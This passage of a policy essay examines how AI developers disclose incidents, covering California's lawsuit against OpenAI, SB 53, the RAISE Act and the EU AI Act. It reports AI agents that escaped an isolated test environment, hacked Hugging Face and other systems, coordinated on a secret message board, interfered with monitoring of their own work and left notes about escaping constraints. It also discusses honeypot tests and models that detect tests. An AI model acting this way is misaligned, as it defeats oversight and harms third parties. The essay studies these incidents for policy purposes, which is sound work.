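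OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before 20 July, so the public learned of the pause only after it was over, too late for outsiders to question the decision to resume. Still, no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. Transformer quoted an employee known as Roon, who thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so set back its own research somewhat.

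### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

One of the models behind the July attack was unreleased. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. Hugging Face stopped it two days after detecting it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

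On 16 July Hugging Face reported the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had worked out, largely with their own AI tools, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether they had accessed customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face also went to law enforcement. At the time, the company didn't know whose agents they were.

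When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI did not yet know that it was the source. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected, apparently because it thought it might be a victim. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems and linked it to the hacking test. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

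California's account is a little harsher. It says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. On Willison's timeline, OpenAI had found the problem in its own systems a day before that conversation, but three days after Hugging Face's public notice. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

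OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, so the delay came from its failure to notice sooner, not from concealment. A duty to report can't make a company disclose something it doesn't know. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources.

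OpenAI then released the details in stages. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added to its first account that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. On 5 August, 23 days after the attack ended, it first disclosed, at the Black Hat security conference, that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published their own analysis that day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

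### The Australian websites

Less is publicly known about the Australian case than about the others. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The opening summary of the state's complaint lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the targets of OpenAI's agents. This is probably the same case, although the summary doesn't name a country.

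The state also writes that OpenAI and third parties identified these attacks after the one on Hugging Face. If that includes the Australian case, in which the models reached a government's systems, nobody recognised what had happened for at least eleven days, and possibly for much longer.

A plausible reason is that Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents over a weekend and had AI tools looking for intruders, whereas a few requests to a government website may look much like ordinary traffic. An agent that reads data and changes nothing gives the site's operators little reason to investigate. The developer has a better record because its logs can show which agent made the requests and what it was trying to do, but someone at the company has to read them.

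### What outsiders can detect on their own

Outsiders can detect a model's misconduct on their own only when the model touches something they own or can see. All three events met that condition, but Hugging Face is the only outsider known to have raised the alarm itself, and it needed OpenAI to identify the agents. Participants in the speedrun could read the whole GitHub post but couldn't know that staff had told the model to keep its results on Slack.

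Outsiders could in principle have detected the GitHub case, because the model had reached a public site, but they learned from OpenAI that it was an incident. The same is true of several events that seem never to have left the company. California alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and the alleged intrusion came out as part of the Hugging Face investigation. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could interfere with the monitoring of their own work, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters had reported in July that an internal model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's constraints.

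A company that discloses its own incidents also chooses when to disclose them and how to frame them. OpenAI presented the GitHub case as support for "iterative deployment", its policy of giving a model to a few users first and learning from what goes wrong. That argument has some merit, since the limited use did expose failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. But a company finds it easier to publish a failure it has fixed than one it hasn't, and readers of a voluntary account can't tell whether its examples are typical.

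### What the states asked for

Regulators usually need grounds to demand a company's records, and the Hugging Face attack gave them those grounds. In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they could be run safely. They argued that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

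A letter can't compel an answer, though a company that destroys documents after such a warning risks trouble in court. Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model that caused the trouble, but it had not. The mistake is understandable, because consumer protection officials mostly deal with products on sale.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further. On 20 August its Attorney General's Office signed *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), a legal order to produce documents by 14 September. Four days later, the office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

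The subpoena contains 16 requests, several of which go well beyond Hugging Face. Alabama asked for every document on any other case in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer, account or database without authority. The wording doesn't exclude OpenAI's own computers, so it should also cover intrusions inside the company. Officials also wanted the material on the notes Reuters had described and the names of all employees who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing.

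Under Alabama's subpoena, someone at OpenAI would have to swear that the company had searched diligently and concealed nothing. If OpenAI withheld a document as legally privileged, it would have to give the document's date, author and subject, so officials would at least know that it existed. But the person swearing would work for OpenAI, and the subpoena did not provide for Alabama's staff to examine the systems themselves.

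If OpenAI answered in full, Alabama would learn a good deal about what had gone wrong and whether staff had followed the stated safeguards. It would also learn something about the unreleased model in the hacking test, because one request covers all material on that model. But it would get no list of OpenAI's other internal models and would learn little about how employees use them day to day, because most requests concern testing and incidents. The answers were due 65 days after the attack began, and they would go to the state's lawyers.

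California's investigation became the more consequential one. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the state's subpoena to September, citing the office of state Attorney General Rob Bonta, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. September has the better source, but both may be right, because the state refers to "subpoenas" in its complaint and could have served another one later.

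### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have reason to believe but have not yet proved.

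The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The GitHub post, the Hugging Face attack and the Australian case make up less than 4% of that total, even if all three belong to it.

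CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The passage that gives the figure doesn't define a loss of control, so the figure might include both an attack on another company and an agent that wandered briefly into a colleague's files. But it covers only testing, so any cases in which employees lost control of agents during ordinary work might be additional.

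According to the state, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It answered the subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents in general terms. The state concludes that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". In another passage, quoted by the Associated Press, Bonta says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests the subpoenas had not given it what it needed.

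OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

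Part of OpenAI's reply is fair. Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and OpenAI published a lot about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's disclosures were mostly about that one attack, which the victim had already made public, and they don't answer the allegation that it held back information about dozens of others. If OpenAI had a legitimate reason, such as protecting the organisations its agents had reached, it could make that case to the court.

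The state brings two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about safety, so a developer that had promised less would be harder to sue on that ground. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. If a court accepted this argument, it could restrict how a company handles a model it never sells, without having to decide when the model was "deployed".

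If California's suit goes forward, the state's lawyers will be able to demand documents and testimony under a judge's supervision, and that may be the most useful thing the suit brings to outsiders. The financial penalties may matter less. California asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

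According to NPR, California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures to build its case, so the suit may also lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to publish less. But a company that stayed silent and then suffered a leak would look worse in court than one that had spoken up. A reporting duty for every developer would reduce the problem, since no company could then gain an advantage by keeping quiet.

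### What general US law requires

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States had no general law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a September 2026 CNA explainer. Several older laws require companies to report certain events, but each applies only to a particular kind of harm.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule didn't apply to OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares in July 2026. If it had applied, and OpenAI had decided on Monday 20 July that the Hugging Face attack was material, the company would have had until Friday 24 July to disclose it, three days later than it actually did. A benchmark entry on GitHub probably wouldn't have mattered enough to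 investors to count as material.

All 50 states require companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. Some federal laws add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. These rules protect the people whose data a company holds, so they apply to the company that was breached. In July that was Hugging Face, which would have had to notify people if the agents had reached personal information covered by these laws. State laws like these would probably do little for Australians whose data was on their own government's websites.

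Suppose that Heron, the imaginary internal model from earlier, spends a weekend deleting the records of failed experiments and reading other researchers' files. Its developer is privately owned. The files contain code and test results but no personal information, and no customer loses anything. Staff discover the damage on Monday and restore the records from a backup. None of these laws would require the company to tell anyone, although the incident would be important evidence about whether Heron is safe to use. According to CNA, a company in this position may have no clear obligation to disclose what it found.

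Other federal powers apply only after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, and the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly let its AI commit a crime. Both agencies would first have to learn of the event. California's SB 53 includes a reporting requirement written for AI, but the legal commentator Mackenzie Arnold wrote on Twitter that even the Hugging Face attack seemed to fall outside it, Transformer reported.

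Members of Congress have proposed going further. One bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one was harmed. Another proposal would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions. A duty to report evasion would probably have covered the GitHub post as soon as OpenAI understood what the model had done, so officials would have learned of the case weeks earlier. It would have helped less with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't discover that its agents had gone astray until six days after it ended.

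## Confidential risk summaries under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, already requires some reporting on internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Under the law (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), the largest developers must plan for the risks of using their own models internally and send the state a confidential summary of those risks about every three months. They must also report a narrow class of serious incidents. New York has passed a nearly identical law, the RAISE Act.

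*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better laws.

### Who has to report

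SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them must report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of internal risk.

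Revenue is an odd test for who must report on internal use, since a company can run a powerful model for its own staff without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build only one product, could have little revenue for years, and during that time it would not have to send the state any summaries, however capable its models became. SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

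The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter for a model that a company builds for an agency and never sells.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model. It defines "deploying" as making the model available to a third party. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count, and neither does lending the model to an outside organisation mainly for testing. The testing exemption is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason to avoid outside tests. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the duty to publish would not have applied until April, when a small group of cybersecurity partners got it.

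### What the company has to publish

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, several of which concern internal use. The company must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

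"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that quietly spoils a colleague's experiments would fall far below this threshold unless the company thought the same behaviour could lead to harm on that scale.

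Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the law requires a framework but sets no minimum standard for its contents. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, promises to "review risks as appropriate before extensive internal use". It would be hard to prove that the company broke this promise. If it instead promised to run 24 hours of alignment tests before more than 50 staff got access, the Attorney General could sue if it skipped them. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by making a specific promise.

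The framework is at least public, so reporters, customers and rivals can see how vague it is. The company must review it every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If a company weakens its rules on internal use, it therefore has to do so publicly, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether staff follow them.

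### The summary that goes to Cal OES

Every three months, SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't define what counts as reasonable, and it doesn't explicitly allow Cal OES to reject a schedule.

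Companies file through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page says the portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also submit, and the periodic internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know their contents. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't get one through a records request.

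SB 53 requires little of the officials who receive the summaries. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but it has no such duty for the summaries. Officials may also pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Kwon and Casper cite this clause when they discuss the summaries, but it doesn't mention them. An official could still argue that another agency's staff need to know what a summary says.

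From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report does not cover internal-use summaries, so legislators would learn nothing from it about whether companies were relying more on unreleased models, unless one of those models had caused a reportable incident.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

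A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with internal use.

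California officials said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition covers four kinds of event, and it is easy to see why most of them don't fit:

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the attack.
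- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The agents did carry out a cyberattack with little or no human supervision, but no public account puts the harm anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. Stolen data might count towards the total, because SB 53 includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price would not.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again without a reported injury.
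- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The deception clause comes closest to applying, since it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that relays software packages, which let them reach the internet from an environment OpenAI meant to isolate. They also coordinated through a secret message board. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to draw out an attack on its own containment. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously "deceptive", and the company would be the first to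 judge whether the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. I expect most companies' lawyers would conclude that it didn't.

Even if the attack had counted, the report might have told officials little new. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have had until 4 August to report, but it told the public on 21 July. The deadline would matter more for an incident with no victim who could disclose it. OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could interfere with the monitoring of their own work is closer to what the deception clause describes. If agents actually did this by deceiving the company, and the increase in risk was large enough, OpenAI would have to tell Cal OES even if nobody outside had noticed.

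State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Lawmakers may not get an official prompt to revisit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

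### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, and that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta hadn't triggered it either.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, meaning cases in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential data. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security controls.

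This would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably the access to Australian government websites if that happened during training or a test. It would cover much less of ordinary internal use. Once forty researchers use Heron every day to write code, that use is neither training nor evaluation, and an agent that broke into another researcher's files would not have harmed a third party. OpenAI's second request might make such a break-in less likely, but as quoted it concerns protections and doesn't mention reporting. The first request is also for monitoring, and a duty to monitor helps outsiders only if the company must tell someone what it finds.

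The request still matters because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident and was asking for a wider legal duty. It is less clear how far this reversed the company's earlier position. Engadget reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill belongs to the legislative session that began in 2025, so Engadget may have confused it with SB 1047. Diario TI notes that OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented state rules in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, without naming SB 53, and calls the new position a change of emphasis. OpenAI now describes state laws as a possible basis for a national standard.

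### How much an official could learn

SB 53 does not define "extensively", so Heron's developer could say that use became extensive only when every employee had the model. Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to how long staff have used a model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on its output.

The vague word "extensive" leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because it appears only in the clause about reviewing safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The clauses on summaries and on managing catastrophic risk refer simply to "internal use". A company therefore can't leave a model out of its summary just because only forty people use it. But it can use the word's vagueness to put off a safety review, and without the review there may be no assessment to summarise.

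The company also decides which changes to a model matter. Its framework must explain how it decides when a modified model requires new disclosures, but these are the public disclosures that accompany a release. SB 53 doesn't require a report when a developer changes a model it uses only internally, however large the change. If the developer kept training Heron after its last assessment, officials would learn of it in the next summary at the earliest, and only if the company had assessed the risk again.

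The law also sets almost no requirements for what a summary must contain. The company doesn't have to name its internal models, say how many it has or attach test results. Kwon and Casper stress that officials get no evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs. The phrase "any assessment" is also weak, because a company that made none during the quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. But if the company has promised quarterly assessments in its own framework, skipping one would be a breach.

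Finally, nobody verifies the summary. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a developer's systems or demand the evidence behind a claim. Its tools work mainly after something has gone wrong, although Ziosi and co-authors describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies say. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the office first has to learn of the breach, perhaps from an employee whom the law protects against retaliation. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

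Charnock and colleagues are less worried about dishonesty because, they argue, developers have only weak incentives to mislead when regulators can later use what they wrote against them. I think that is right about specific claims. If a company writes that human experts reviewed 70% of the changes to its training code, an investigator can later check this against the logs. But a claim that risk "remains low" would be very hard to prove false, and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The penalty also does little to discourage misleading statements, since one violation would cost at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company that owes summaries.

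Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may improve their practices when competitors publicly demonstrate better ones, because they want to look like the best in the industry. Confidential summaries can't create this pressure because rivals, customers and the press never see them. When Anthropic shared the private version of its August risk report with METR, METR could publicly disagree with the company about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold. A summary that goes only to Cal OES doesn't allow for this kind of public disagreement.

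The table sets out what SB 53 provides on the five things outsiders would want to know about internal models.

| Question | What the law provides | Who gets it, and when | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal systems exist? | No list; a company may choose to name models in its summary | Cal OES, about every three months | Nobody |
| What can they do? | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | Cal OES on the same schedule; the public at release, if there is one | Nobody before release |
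| How do staff use them? | The framework's general approach, plus whatever the company adds to its summary | The public and Cal OES | Nobody |
| Does the company follow its safeguards? | A duty to comply with its own framework and not to mislead | The Attorney General, if a breach comes to light | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| What has gone wrong? | Critical safety incidents only | Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES reviews the developer's report |

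### Will the summary arrive before the release?

Even excellent summaries may not reach Cal OES before a model is released. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it on 7 April. If a developer reports every 91 days and uses a model internally for 42 days before release, there is about a 46% chance (42/91) that a reporting date falls within those 42 days.

The calculation assumes that the reporting dates are exactly 91 days apart and that the day staff get the model is unrelated to those dates. A report falls before the release only if staff get the model during the last 42 days of a cycle. More generally, if a model spends *w* days in internal use before release and reports come every *r* days, the chance that a report falls before the release is *w*/*r*, or 100% if *w* is at least *r*.

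| Internal use before release | Report every 30 days | Report every 91 days | Report every 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 70% | 23% | 12% |
| 42 days | 100% | 46% | 23% |
| 182 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is close to the case of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for about six months. The top row matches the three weeks that METR had GPT-5 before its release, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, though OpenAI may have been using the model for longer. The right-hand column shows the results if a company treated reporting twice a year as a "reasonable schedule".

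Even a summary filed before a model's release may give the state little notice. If a developer files every 91 days and uses a model internally for 42 days before release, officials would have at least two weeks' notice only 31% of the time. For a model with Mythos Preview's dates, a developer filing on the last day of each calendar quarter would have filed on 31 March, 35 days after internal use began and a week before the announcement. If it had filed on 15 February and 17 May instead, the state would have received its first summary covering the model 40 days after the announcement.

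The assumptions here probably make the law look better than it is. I assumed that the summary covers every model in use on the day the company files, but SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments, and a company may not have finished an assessment for a model that staff got access to last week. A company could also give staff access to a model just after filing. But a careful company might file early if it had something important to report.

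The timing is better for a model that the company never releases. A reporting date always comes within 91 days, and the average wait is about a month and a half. The summary may be the only routine document about that model that any official ever receives, so its contents matter more.

### New York's version

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the RAISE Act's text on frameworks and internal use is substantially the same as SB 53's. New York also requires confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act leaves "extensively" undefined and provides no independent check. It covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

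New York goes further than California in two ways. Kwon and Casper report that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. California has no register and relies on officials to work out which companies the law covers. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

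The faster deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, even if the attack had qualified. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the attack public. The RAISE Act also takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the legal site Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied to any incident in 2026.

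The register names only companies, but New York could also require each company to keep on file a list of its internal frontier models, with the date staff first got access to each one, and to update it within a few days of any change. This would take little extra work, since Charnock and colleagues expect that developers would need to inventory their internal models anyway before they could report on them properly. Officials would then at least know which systems exist and could notice when a summary left one out.

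### What a useful report would contain

Both laws let the company decide what goes in the summary, and two proposals from 2026 suggest what it should contain. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a report that argues why internal use is acceptably safe. It should address the risk that a model misbehaves on its own and the risk that an employee misuses or steals one. For each, the company should say whether the model or the employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm.

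Evidence about a misbehaving model's means includes the share of engineering tasks it can complete in the company's own code base. Evidence about motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, in which researchers give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave. As evidence about opportunity, the company should report how much code goes into its systems without human review and what fraction of known bad behaviour its monitors catch.

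Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments based on means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments based on opportunity hold up only if the company keeps testing its safeguards by attacking them. They think companies will eventually have to rely mostly on motive, which is the hardest to measure, since a model may behave well only because it detects a test.

The IAPS guide also recommends reporting on any system that poses more risk than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change seriously undermines its last safety argument, the company should send a full update within 14 days. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. If a model were used internally for 42 days before release, the 14-day deadline would guarantee officials at least four weeks' notice, provided the company recognised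 on the first day that its old argument no longer held.

Charnock and colleagues start from a list of questions under four headings:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- Usage: which tasks staff give them, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work on the training process humans review.
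- Safety mitigations: which safeguards the company has, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

If a company will answer only four questions, they would ask which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it has in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

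The two proposals overlap a good deal. The IAPS guide is better at making a company defend a conclusion, because a company following it would present the strongest counterarguments and explain any missing evidence. Charnock and colleagues' list is easier for an official to use, since anybody can see whether a company has answered a question. These researchers also want companies to report new uses of internal models even when the old safety argument still covers those uses, which the IAPS guide would not always require.

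The IAPS guide asks the company to show that internal use adds little risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. This standard worries me because, although it is reasonable while public models are fairly safe, it gets looser as they become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern, that a developer could justify its own practices by pointing to a competitor with weaker governance.

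Under SB 53, Heron's developer could arguably send Cal OES nothing more than this:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models this quarter under our published framework. We concluded that the risk remains low and that our safeguards are adequate.

A short report along the lines of the two proposals might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

> Heron is our most capable internal model. It completes 61% of a fixed set of 200 past engineering tasks from our code base, compared with 44% for our best public model. About 400 staff use Heron, and 30 of them have a version without refusal training. Heron agents write code, launch experiments and prepare training data. The longest run without human steering lasted nine hours. Human experts reviewed 70% of the changes to our training process, and a second AI model reviewed the rest. We staged 50 acts of sabotage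 to test our monitoring, and it caught 46. In ordinary use, we found two sessions in which agents searched for passwords they had no permission to use. Neither agent found any. We think the risk of a catastrophe is low. Heron did not misbehave in any of 200 honeypot tests. The best argument against our conclusion is that Heron's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 48 of those tests, so it may behave worse when it does not suspect one.

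The longer version is under 200 words, and a company that takes safety seriously would already have most of these figures. An official wouldn't need to be an AI expert to ask what the monitoring missed in the other four cases, or to notice next quarter that human review had dropped from 70% to 40%. The figures could still be wrong, and the official couldn't check them without access to the company, but a false figure would be much easier to punish than a false reassurance.

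Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that the value of any reporting system depends on whether regulators can assess the reports they receive. SB 53 doesn't say what expertise Cal OES should have.

### The case for confidentiality

The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that reports on incidents and internal use should stay confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if made public. This reason is most convincing for details of safeguards. Maheshwari and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They add that companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

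The other reason for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. Heron's developer might tell Cal OES that its monitoring missed four of 50 staged acts of sabotage, but omit the figure if it expected the press to report it. Confidentiality doesn't fully solve this problem, because SB 53 does not prohibit the state's lawyers from using a summary against the company that wrote it. After California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, a cautious legal department may advise sending as little as possible.

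Neither reason justifies keeping everything in the longer example confidential. An attacker gains little from learning that human experts review 70% of changes to the training process, or that the best internal model is well ahead of the public one. Competitors might learn something, but a company could redact the most sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues note that a company could produce the public version with little extra work from the confidential summaries it already has to write.

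California could also publish an anonymised digest of the summaries, as it will for incidents. I doubt this would work well, because so few companies train models at this scale that readers could often guess which one was being described. Publishing each summary after a delay, with security details removed, seems better. Six months after filing, most of the commercial information would be out of date, and outsiders could compare what the company had told the state with what they had learned since.

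## The EU AI Act and models that are never sold

California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no clause that plainly covers or excludes it. A company's obligations to European officials for a model it never sells therefore depend on how those officials, and eventually a court, interpret a few definitions.

One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Companies that provide one must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, so any frontier model would meet the Act's.

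These duties start when a company places the model "on the market". If the developer of Heron, our imaginary model, sells a version to European customers in month six, the Act clearly applies. It is much less clear whether the Act applies if only the company's own staff ever use Heron.

### The argument that the Act applies

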